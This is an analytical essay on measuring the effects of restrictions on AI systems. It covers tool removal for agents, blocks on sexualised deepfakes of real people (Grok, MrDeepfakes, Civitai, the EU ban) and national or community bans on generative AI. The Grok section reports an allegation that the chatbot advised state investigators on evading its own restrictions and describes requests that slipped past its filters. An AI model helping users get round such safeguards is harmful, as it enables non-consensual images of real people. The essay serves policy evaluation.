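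In one setting, Li gave a quarter of the calls no chance of appearing in the log, then compared a trained policy with simple word matching. Neither policy's value could be identified from the log in any of the five runs. The difference between them wasn't identified either, and its bounds had an average width of 0.13. Making the trained policy do nothing wherever its choice was untested raised the width to 0.21, because word matching still made some of those untested calls and their unknown values no longer cancelled in the difference. Having the trained policy use the word-matching choice in those cases instead identified the difference in all five runs.

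However, once Li allowed for sampling error, the lower bound on the improvement was not above zero in any of the 15 runs, even though the trained policies were better. In the setting without missing calls, two of them were right 84% and 86% of the time, compared with 70% for word matching. The bounds were low because each test set had only 57 to 132 requests and Li used Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality gives a wide margin of error, since it holds for any distribution of outcomes within the stated limits.

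Suppose a test set has 100 decisions, two policies differ on 30 of them, and the log records a probability of 0.06 for each of the new policy's choices. The 95% margin of error is then about ±2.5, while the largest possible improvement is 0.6. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 250,000 decisions. A large developer may have that many, so Li's negative result is mainly a sample-size problem that more records can solve.

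### Tasks with several steps

Li evaluates only single decisions and warns against applying the method unchanged to longer tasks, because changing an agent's first action can alter everything that follows. An agent that saved a draft in step 2 may still have sent an email in step 6, so the final outcome doesn't show what would have happened without an email tool.

To estimate the effect of removing a tool, an analyst needs tasks in which the agent never used it, and must multiply the probabilities of the agent's choices to get the chance of avoiding the tool throughout each task. If a task offers five occasions to send an email and the agent saves a draft instead with probability 0.2 each time, it will avoid sending email in only about one in 3,000 such tasks. Each task without a sent email must then represent about 3,000 tasks in the estimate. The effect may still be point-identified, but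 the estimate could be too noisy to use even with a large log.

### When the agent plans differently

So far, we have assumed that removing the tool changes only the decisions in which the agent would have used it. But the agent may look for another way to do the task, much as a chatbot user may rephrase a blocked request. If it can run code, it might write a program that sends the email. It might also give up, ask the user for help or skip earlier steps that no longer serve a purpose.

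Removing a tool can affect tasks in which the agent never used it. Suppose an agent can delete files and restore them from a backup. It may delete files freely because it can restore them, even in tasks where it never needs to. If the developer removes the restore tool, the agent may delete fewer files, or it may go on as before and cause permanent losses. Replay would flag only the tasks with a restore call, so more tasks could change than it flags.

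Li's simulation shows how taking tools away from an agent could increase harm. One group of tools checked approvals before changing a record, while cheaper and more powerful alternatives did not. A policy that always used the tools with full checks caused no unsafe outcomes, so removing those tools could push an agent towards more dangerous ones. Training without three of the tools also reduced one policy's average score from 0.51 to 0.36.

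Another of Li's policies acted only when the log contained at least five similar examples of a call and the predicted result was good enough. It acted in 44% of tasks and had unsafe outcomes in 0.62% of all tasks, compared with 73% and 0.50% for the less cautious version. The difference in unsafe outcomes is small and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that acting less often made the policy safer.

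A language model may also call a function when none is suitable. Li gave two small Qwen2.5 models 128 requests for which none of the listed functions was suitable. The instructions allowed them to choose no function, but neither model ever did. If a developer removes the right tool for a task, models like these will probably call the wrong one. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

### World models and grounding

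In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) bound how much can be learned from an agent's records about what it will do in a changed environment, using the same kind of bounds that other researchers use for the effects of policies. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on unobserved factors. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, where utility measures how well the outcome meets the agent's goal. It doesn't need to have anything like human beliefs, as long as such a model reproduces its behaviour.

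The assumption has some theoretical support. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded if its world model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where it has been observed. A grounded office agent's model correctly predicts how well drafts and emails work while both are available. The model might still be wrong about how well drafts work when the agent can't send emails, and an observer can't tell from the records what the model predicts in that case.

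The agent's preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, according to its world model in the changed environment. With utility between 0 and 1, the gap lies between −1 and +1. If the gap is positive under every world model that fits the records, the observer can rule out the second decision. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains. When there are only two decisions, the two terms mean the same thing.

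### When the records rule out a decision

The paper's first theorem covers a change that fixes some condition, such as the email tool being absent. For each decision, the observer needs three numbers from the records:

- p, the share of all cases in which the condition already held;
- q, the share in which it held and the task was of the kind the observer wants to predict;
- m, the average utility in the cases that q counts.

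After the change, the lowest expected utility that the agent's model could assign to a decision in that kind of task is

q × m / (q + 1 − p),

and the highest is

(q × m + 1 − p) / (q + 1 − p).

An observer can rule out a decision if and only if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other decision.

The product q × m is the utility from cases that already resembled the new situation, and 1 − p is the share of cases in which the condition did not hold. Nobody knows how the agent's model would judge the latter cases after the change, so they count as 0 in the lowest value and 1 in the highest. They are also in the denominator because the change might turn any of them into the kind of task in question.

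If the observer doesn't distinguish between kinds of task, q equals p and both denominators become 1. The limits are then p × m and p × m + 1 − p, which are Manski's no-assumption bounds applied to what the agent expects instead of what happens. For a tool that was never absent, p is 0, so the limits are 0 and 1 and the records rule out nothing.

### A medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects the outcome. The system has learned exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. A hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that always sets blood pressure to level 1. Which treatment would it choose?

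The example has five equally common types of patient. In the table, 1 is a good outcome and 0 a bad one. Each pair gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure level | Outcomes in the records | Outcomes at level 1, world model A | Outcomes at level 1, world model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
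| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both world models fit the records perfectly, but a system with model A would choose treatment 1 and a system with model B would choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already at level 1, and differ only about the others.

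Level 1 occurs in 40% of patients, so p in the formula is 0.4. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half of the time. The expected utility of treatment 1 is between 0.4 and 1.0, and that of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, but the records have narrowed its width from 2 to 1.2.

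### Why rare conditions make prediction harder

If p is the same for both decisions and the observer doesn't distinguish between kinds of task, the theorem reduces to a simple rule. The observer can rule out the worse decision only if the two average utilities, in cases where the condition already held, differ by more than (1 − p)/p.

| Share of cases in which the condition already held | Difference in average utility needed to rule out a decision |
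|---|---|
| 95% | more than 0.05 |
| 90% | more than 0.11 |
| 75% | more than 0.33 |
| 60% | more than 0.67 |
| 50% or less | impossible |

In the medical example the difference is 0.5, so the observer could predict treatment 1 if more than two-thirds of patients had level 1. For the office agent, the email tool would have to be missing in more than half of the recorded tasks before the observer could predict anything, and a tool that fails 2% of the time is missing far less often than that.

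Predicting behaviour in one kind of task is harder still. Suppose the tool was absent in 95% of cases, and a tenth of those were requests to contact a customer. The required difference for such requests rises from 0.05 to 0.53, because the theorem allows the change to affect which kinds of task occur. If the developer knew that it wouldn't, the requirement would be less strict.

Records from several environments can help. Suppose the developer plans to remove two tools and has already observed a grounded agent in an environment without one of them. The developer then only needs to know how often the other tool was missing there. If the plan were to remove a single tool, the equivalent would be an environment where someone had already tried the restriction.

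### Changing the assumptions

The medical example assumes that the agent is perfectly grounded, always maximises expected utility and pursues exactly the goal that the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues show what happens when they relax some of these assumptions, or when the observer knows less about the change.

| Situation | Bounds on the preference for treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | −0.4 to 0.8 |
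| The world model's probabilities differ from the true ones by a distance of up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The system pursues a related goal, which is met in at least 90% of cases where the measured outcome is good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The system's goal is unknown | −1 to 1 |
| New patients are at level 1 in 90% of cases, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1 |

The second row comes from a random search, so the exact bounds may be slightly wider. If the agent only approximately maximises utility, the observer can rule out a decision only when it is worse by more than a stated margin.

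If the agent knows that its tools have changed but not how, the preference gap could be anything from −1 to +1, however extensive the records are. The developer should therefore tell the agent which tool is gone.

An additional assumption can narrow the range instead. Suppose the email tool sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the task, and the agent's world model reflects this. The agent's expected utilities without the tool then equal its average utilities during those failures, even if failures are rare. In the medical example, if blood pressure were also unrelated to everything else about the patients, the averages would be 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 0, and the observer could predict that the agent would choose treatment 1. A developer could create this situation by switching the tool off at random in 1% of tasks, and could also use those tasks to measure directly what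 the agent does without the tool and how the tasks end.

### Harm and fairness

Bellot and colleagues also ask what can be inferred from records about the harm an agent expects. They count a decision as harmful to a person who would have done well under a default decision but does badly under the one made. Let e be the share of people who do well under the decision and e₀ the share who do well under the default. The expected harm then lies between the larger of 0 and e₀ − e, and the smaller of e₀ and 1 − e. The paper's printed formula doesn't fit this definition, because it gives a harm of 1 instead of 0 when everyone does well under both decisions.

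For ordinary patients in the medical example, e is 0.6 for treatment 1 and e₀ is 0.4 for treatment 0. Treatment 1 is better on average, but the system could expect it to harm anywhere between 0% and 40% of them. These bounds apply only to the environment in the records. After a restriction, e and e₀ would themselves be uncertain, so the range could be wider.

The records provide even less information about fairness. The paper counts a decision as fair if the person's expected utility would have been the same had they belonged to another group. The bounds on the difference in expected utility always include zero and have a width of 1. No record of an agent's behaviour can therefore show that it expects its decisions to be unfair in this sense, or close to fair.

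### Agents that are not rational or grounded

One objection is that real agents are not perfectly rational and may misunderstand even familiar environments. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not suit every system. For example, an agent trained never to take certain actions may not maximise expected utility. Their models also exclude feedback loops, such as an agent acting, reading the result and acting again, and their theorems assume unlimited data.

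The objection mostly weakens the cases in which the theorem rules out a decision. If a perfectly rational agent's records fit several choices, allowing for irrational agents as well can't reduce the number of possible choices. A different assumption, such as that the agent mostly repeats its habits, might narrow the range. But records from an agent that has always had a tool can't show whether it would keep its habits without the tool.

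The paper proves theorems but does not test them on language models. Bellot and colleagues cite evidence that these models contain some representation of the world. For example, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. This evidence makes the world-model assumption more plausible, but doesn't show that an agent is grounded in the sense the theorems need.

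### Running the agent without the tool

These limits apply to someone who has only the records, such as a regulator. A developer can also run the agent on stored tasks with the email tool removed and see which call it makes next, much as OpenAI had new models answer old ChatGPT conversations. This measures the restricted agent's next choice instead of inferring it from a world model. If the original agent sometimes made the same call in similar tasks, the logs also contain evidence about that call's outcome. Asking the agent what it would do is easier, but Bellot and colleagues warn that its answer may not match its behaviour.

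Once the agent makes a call that differs from the stored task, the record no longer shows what would happen next. The developer then needs a test environment that responds to the new actions, and some researchers have trained language models to simulate one. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that such a simulator needs examples from a variety of agents, because training it only on expert agents was not enough when behaviour changed. In an online shopping test, agents used a simulator to check purchases before making them. More checks did not always improve the results, partly because repeated checking changed the agents' behaviour and could make the simulation less accurate. A simulator trained only on logs from an agent that could always send emails might fail in the same way, since an agent without that tool could end up in situations those logs rarely contain.

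## Blocking sexualised AI images of real people

People who lose access to one image generator can look for another. Companies and legislatures have tried several times to stop people from making sexualised AI images of real people without their consent, but each attempt covered one website, one company's product or one step in the supply of such images. No one has tested a block across every major image generator and every route to it, including apps, websites and accounts on social networks.

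The narrower measures are useful because they show some of what people do after a block, which replay cannot. The main difficulty in learning from them is that people can move to services the measures did not cover. A company can count how many fewer images its own product makes, but a legislator needs to know how many fewer are made across all services.

### X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026

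Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owned the social network X in December 2025. Late that month, users began asking Grok's public account on X to undress people in photographs. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

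Conger and colleagues used two AI models to classify 525,000 of these images and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised. A sample that large has a sampling error of less than one percentage point, so the estimates probably differ mostly because of definitions. The Center included images of men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also could not establish whether the people shown had consented, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* notes, so neither figure is a count of non-consensual images.

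X restricted the account in two steps.

| Date | Restriction | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying users can create images through Grok on X | Grok's website and app, and X for paying users |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X no longer edits photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for any user; X also blocks generating such images in places where they are illegal | Grok's website and app, and generating such images on X where they are legal |

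The second row follows the company's statement, as quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). After the first step, the website still required no login or payment, according to *Grok'd*, an analysis by the research group CIR. Conger and colleagues found that after the second step, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

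AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured the change on X. In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok's account made between 25 December and 1 January, about half showed people in minimal attire. The share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts.

### What the falling share shows about volume

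If the share of images showing people in minimal attire falls from 50% to 10%, their number usually falls too, because the total would have to rise at least fivefold to offset the change. But Grok's output on X had just risen fourteenfold, from about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before Musk's post to about 490,000 a day in the next nine. Half of 35,000 is 17,500, while a tenth of 490,000 is 49,000. If the account had still been as busy in mid-January as it was at the peak, it would have made more of these images each day than before the surge.

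It was probably not that busy, because Conger and colleagues report that the limit of 8 January significantly reduced the number of images. But the share alone would not show this reduction. If the paywall had removed 90% of all requests without changing what people asked for, the number of sexualised images would have fallen by 90% and the share would have stayed at 50%. The fall in the share is therefore evidence that the mix of images changed, perhaps because X blocked certain requests or paying users asked for different things.

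The timing makes it harder to tell which step worked. AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13 and 14 January, and X announced the block on editing on the 14th. X may have introduced the block before announcing it, or the earlier paywall may have driven away the people who wanted these images. The craze may also have been fading by itself. Without a similar service that X left unrestricted, a before-and-after comparison has to treat the whole change as an effect of the restrictions.

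The share also covers only images posted by one account, so someone who moved from X to Grok's website lowered it as much as someone who stopped making sexualised images. Images of people in leotards might not count as showing minimal attire, although the people pictured might see little difference.

Later evidence suggests the block was incomplete as well as narrow. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* describes lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026. Virginia alleges that users could still make non-consensual images through the website and the app, and that Grok sometimes gave state investigators advice on evading its restrictions. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections. In February, Reuters had found that Grok still made sexualised images after users told it that the people in them had not consented. These reports indicate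 that the block can fail but don't measure how often, so an analyst cannot assume that a block stops everything it is meant to stop.

### The displacement bound

Let h be the number of images that a block actually stops on the routes it covers. Let s be the number of extra images that people make elsewhere for each image stopped. The total then falls by h and rises by s × h, so the change is

−h + s × h = −h(1 − s).

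Suppose people make 100 such images a day across all services, and a block on one service stops 40 of them.

| Extra images elsewhere per image stopped (s) | Change in the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | −40 |
| 0.5 | −20 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +20 |

If s is between 0 and 1, the change lies between −40 and 0. Assuming that s is at most 1 rules out an increase, so it has the same effect as assuming monotone response for the total. If s could be as high as 1.5, the bounds are −40 and +20. With no limit on s, there is no upper bound, because the number of images people could make has no maximum.

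The formula resembles the one for users who get around a chatbot filter, but s can exceed 1, unlike r, which was a share of users. Someone who moves from a general chatbot to an app built for undressing people may make more images there than before. News coverage of a ban may also introduce new people to the alternatives. If the images on X had been inspiring people to make similar ones elsewhere, s could be negative. With an s of −0.25, the total in the illustration would fall by 50.

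The value of h is often uncertain too. If h is between 30 and 50 and s is between 0 and 0.5, the total falls by between 15 and 50. If s could be as high as 1.5, the change lies between −50 and +25. The worst case then gets worse if h could be higher, because each additional blocked image could lead to more than one elsewhere.

Counting images also treats them all as equally harmful. Let w be the harm of a displaced image relative to a blocked one. The change in harm, measured in blocked images, is then −h(1 − s × w). Grok posted its images publicly on X, often as replies that victims and their acquaintances could read. If an image made privately does half as much harm, w is 0.5, and even complete displacement (s = 1) reduces harm by the equivalent of 20 blocked images. If private images are more explicit and people pass them on, w might be 1.2, and complete displacement would increase harm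 by the equivalent of 8 blocked images.

X's restrictions provide some information about h and almost none about s. Estimating s would require measuring activity on the services people might have moved to.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied sexual deepfake services after two events in spring 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly when notified. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down and said that a critical service provider had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the act caused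 the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one because they were a week apart.

The researchers collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, from three sites that host these images. The sites are the anonymous message board 4chan and two others, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. For each site, they counted weekly posts in the sections devoted to fake or AI-generated images. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the past two months.

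To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used synthetic control. This method builds a comparison series as a weighted average of units that the event should not have affected, which here were sections of the same site for other kinds of pornography. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A program chooses them so that the average follows the affected section as closely as possible before the event. If Y is the number of posts in the affected section in some later week, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the numbers in the other sections, the estimated effect in that week is

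Y − (w₁ × C₁ + w₂ × C₂ + …).

Suppose a deepfake section had 100 posts a week before the event, and two other sections had 60 and 140. Weighting those two sections equally gives 100, which matches the deepfake section. If they later rise to 70 and 150, the method predicts 110 posts a week for the deepfake section. If the actual count is 150, the estimated effect is an increase of 40 posts a week.

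Such a gap could arise by chance, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran placebo tests. They repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it were the affected one, and compared how much worse each prediction became after the event. If the prediction for the deepfake section worsened the most out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, the lowest possible with that many sections. The 4chan comparison had only ten sections, so its lowest possible p-value is 0.1.

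| Site and section | Outcome | Average weekly gap after the events | Rank in the placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | new contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | new contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
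| Website B, fakes | posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The 4chan section is a board where people ask others to find or make sexual images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and classified 86.1% as requests for fake explicit images of real people, mostly private individuals such as classmates and colleagues. They conclude that the two events moved activity elsewhere without suppressing it.

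### Growth that the closure may not explain

On Website A, activity began to diverge from the comparison series in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the act, or reacted to the UK's Online Safety Act, which required sites to submit a risk assessment by 16 March. When they repeated the analysis with 16 March as the event date, the average gap was similar, at 762.7 posts and 102.7 new contributors a week, and the prediction deteriorated even more sharply.

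This shows that the growth was real, but not what caused it. Moving the start date to the point where two lines diverge necessarily makes the divergence look sharper, because the period before the event no longer includes the weeks when the prediction was already failing. MrDeepfakes was still open in March, so its closure cannot explain the early growth.

Better image generators could explain faster growth in a deepfake section after the event. The comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, which would not have grown when AI tools became cheaper or easier to use. The weights can reproduce the deepfake section's growth up to the event, but not a later acceleration that affects only AI images. Such images were already spreading quickly. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that the explicit share of images on Civitai, a site where people share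 image-generating models and their output, rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The placebo tests do not address the effect of better generators, because none of the placebo sections was for AI images.

The other two sites also have problems. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April. The site came back three days before the vote, so it was still recovering when the period after the vote began. Users of Website B label their own posts, and some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated". Posts would then fall in one section and rise in the other even if the content stayed the same.

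The estimates don't give a value for s either, because that would require knowing how much activity the closure of MrDeepfakes removed. The study reports only the site's lifetime total of 48,734 posts in seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. Activity on MrDeepfakes may have been well above its average by the end, and a post on one site may contain more than a post on the other. But people who just moved to another site would not have posted five times as much, so much of the growth probably came from other causes or from newcomers.

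The sample also consists of three sites that already hosted these images and survived. It leaves out MrDeepfakes itself, private chat groups and any site where activity fell, so total activity could have fallen even though all three sites grew. The study does contradict the hope that a new federal crime and the loss of a leading site would frighten these communities into stopping, since it found no sign of that in the first five months. But it also found no evidence that the three sites were taking images down, so it is weak evidence of how a well-enforced law would work.

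Older cases show the same pattern. Reddit banned its deepfake forum in February 2018, when it had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many of them moved to MrDeepfakes, which opened within about a week of the ban (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two large sites for sex advertisements that closed in 2018, shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on foreign sites that US law could not reach.

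### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's ban on adapters that imitate real people allows a rough count of what a site removed and what reappeared elsewhere. Adapters are small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw a particular thing, such as one person's face and body, and they make up many of the files on Civitai. In January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters labelled as imitating a real person, about 15% of all adapters on the site. Civitai banned them in May, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that users then organised an effort to save more than 5,000 of the banned adapters and upload them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the adapters stayed up for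 nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

If Civitai still had about 33,800 of these adapters when it banned them, about 15% were re-uploaded. Using that share as s, the formula gives a drop of roughly 28,800 in the number of adapters available on the two sites. This displacement rate is fairly low, and much lower than one might expect from the MrDeepfakes study.

The 15% figure counts adapters, but the harm comes from images, and one adapter can produce any number of them. If the users who saved the collection chose the most popular adapters, and those had accounted for 80% of use, most people could still have found what they wanted. The count also leaves out other destinations, such as private channels and a website that archives material from Civitai to escape its moderation. Adapters that people had already downloaded still work without being hosted anywhere, and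 no site can remove them from their owners' computers. So 15% is closer to a lower limit on displacement, and even if it were exact for adapters, s could be much higher for images.

### Would a universal block displace less?

When X limited Grok's account, a user could still make the images on Grok's website. If every major generator and route were blocked, that user would have to find an undressing app or learn to run a model at home, and might not bother. On this view, the displacement seen after a narrow block overstates what a universal block would cause.

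The argument is easier to assess if we divide s into two parts. Let a be the extra images made on other major generators and routes for each image stopped, and let b be the extra images made anywhere else, so that s = a + b. A universal block stops the first part. If people make t further images outside the major generators for each of those, then under the universal block

s = b + t × a.

Suppose that a narrow block stops 40 images, that a is 0.4 and that b is 0.2. The total then falls by 16. Under a universal block, if b stays the same and t is between 0 and 1, s is between 0.2 and 0.6, so stopping these 40 images reduces the total by between 16 and 32. The universal block also stops images that people were already making on the other generators, which would need separate values of h and s. Displacement under the narrow block overstates displacement under the universal block as long as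 t is below 1 and b does not rise.

Two findings suggest that t is low. Grok's output on X rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post, though other tools for undressing photographs had existed for years. That looks more like people joining in with something easy and public than like a fixed demand that would move to another tool. CIR also notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had some basic safeguards, were far less visibly abused at scale, but those tools do not post their images on a social network, so abuse of them is harder to see.

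Stability AI, which releases image models for anyone to download, removed adult material from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2. Users could have trained the model to produce explicit images anyway, but few did. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images, they found 128 results for version 2, compared with at least 179,345 for version 1 and 300,000 for a later model. Most people used the other versions. This shows that a small obstacle can redirect people who have an easy alternative. It doesn't show how many would have done the extra training if every version had been filtered.

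Kamachee and colleagues cite online piracy as a case in which obstacles reduced the total amount of infringement. They point to research finding that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated material, even though determined users could still find it. They also argue that obstacles should matter more for sexual images, because many people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. The analogy is reasonable, except that people who make these images have no legal substitute to turn to, as pirates do.

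Other findings suggest that b could rise. A block on the major companies' services would not cover open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Undressing websites are also an established industry. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 providers with more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, long before the Grok craze. If all the large generators closed at once, these sites would gain potential customers and could afford to advertise more or build better products. In the illustration, if b rose to 0.7 and t was 1, s would be 1.1 and the block would add 4 images.

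A narrow block can also understate the displacement that a broader one would cause, because it gives people little reason to leave. Paying users could stay on X after 8 January, and everyone else could use Grok's own website. Few needed to look for a specialist service, so b may have been close to zero. By contrast, when Reddit and MrDeepfakes closed entire forums, the members all lost their usual place at once, and after the Reddit closure, at least, many settled in the same new one.

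These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different groups. The users who flooded X were mostly responding to something in front of them, while the people on deepfake forums had sought out a community and learned its tools. Using a single s for both groups is likely to mislead. Suppose 30 of the 40 blocked images come from casual users with an s of at most 0.3, and 10 come from committed users with an s of at most 1.5. The casual group's images then fall by at least 21 and the committed group's rise by at most 5, so the total falls by at least 16. Applying the limit of 1.5 to everyone would allow an increase of up to 20.

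The limits of 0.3 and 1.5 are invented, and none of the studies above measured displacement separately for the two groups. A regulator could get better limits by recording visits to undressing sites in the weeks before and after the next restriction on a major generator. Ideally, it would record them separately for people who had used that generator to make sexualised images of real people and people who had not.

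### The European Union's ban

The closest thing to a universal block so far is an amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban extends beyond apps made for undressing people, since providers may not offer any AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such images (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta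 what they were doing about undressing apps on their services.

A ban that applies to everyone may not block all access immediately. On the first day of the EU ban, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce it. If the number of images barely changes in the first months, the reason may be weak enforcement, and the figures would be little help in predicting the effects of a block that worked. Large companies may also comply long before small foreign websites do, which would push users towards those sites at first and make displacement higher early on than later.

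Displacement could also distort a difference-in-differences evaluation of the ban, which would compare the change in the EU with the change elsewhere. Suppose the ban stops 40 images a day on services based in the EU, and users make 20 of them on foreign services instead. The EU figure falls by 40 and the foreign figure rises by 20, so the estimated effect is −60, although the total has fallen by only 20. Counting images by where the user lives would avoid this error, but people who reach a blocked service through a virtual private network appear to live somewhere else.

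## Extending a ban on generative AI to places that never had one

Two studies have evaluated bans on generative AI by comparing places that had a ban with places that did not. One covers Italy, which lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. The other covers 18 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange that banned AI-written answers within about four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both studies estimate the effects of a ban in the places that had one. Predicting what a ban would do in a country or community that never had one requires further assumptions.

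### Difference-in-differences

Both studies use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the place with the ban and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison place without one:

effect = (banned place after − before) − (comparison place after − before).

Looking at changes over time removes lasting differences between the places, such as one having more programmers. Subtracting the comparison place's change removes anything that affected both places equally, such as a holiday season. The remaining difference is the effect of the ban only if both places would have changed by the same amount without it, which is the parallel-trends assumption. The synthetic-control study of deepfake sites needed a similar assumption about its comparison sections.

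The assumption depends on how one measures change. Suppose a community with a ban goes from 100 questions a week to 90, while a larger one without a ban goes from 200 to 170. If the first community would have lost the same number of questions as the second without its ban, it would have fallen to 70, so the ban added 20. If it would have lost the same percentage, it would have fallen to 85, so the ban added 5. The two studies measure proportional changes in questions and programming activity, which is reasonable when places differ greatly in size.

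Nobody can observe how the banned place would have changed without the ban. Researchers usually check whether it and the comparison place followed similar trends before the ban. Similar trends make it more believable that the two would have continued to change in the same way without the ban, but do not prove it.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy until 28 April. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 users who listed their location as Italy, France or Portugal on GitHub, a site where programmers share and collaborate on code. They matched the Italian users with similar users in the other two countries and compared weekly activity in the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it.

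The table shows the results relative to the period before the ban. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Output (new projects, code changes and proposals to merge them) | −6.4% (−10% to −2%) | −0.7% (−6% to +5%) |
| Knowledge sharing (code reviews, problem reports and discussions) | −2.8% (−9% to +4%) | +9.6% (0% to +20%) |
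| Programming languages a user had not used before | −8.4% (−17% to +1%) | +1.3% (−9% to +12%) |

The fall in output is the clearest result. The fall in new languages is significant only at the 10% level.

Bonabi and colleagues say that access to ChatGPT improved all three outcomes, including a 9.6% benefit for knowledge sharing, but that figure compares two periods in which Italians had ChatGPT. If access raised knowledge sharing that much, it should have fallen clearly during the ban, yet the estimate for those weeks is close to zero. The researchers suggest that regaining ChatGPT saved developers time and that they spent some of it helping others, but ChatGPT should have saved them the same time before the ban. Developers may have been catching up on reviews they had put off, or the increase may be due to chance.

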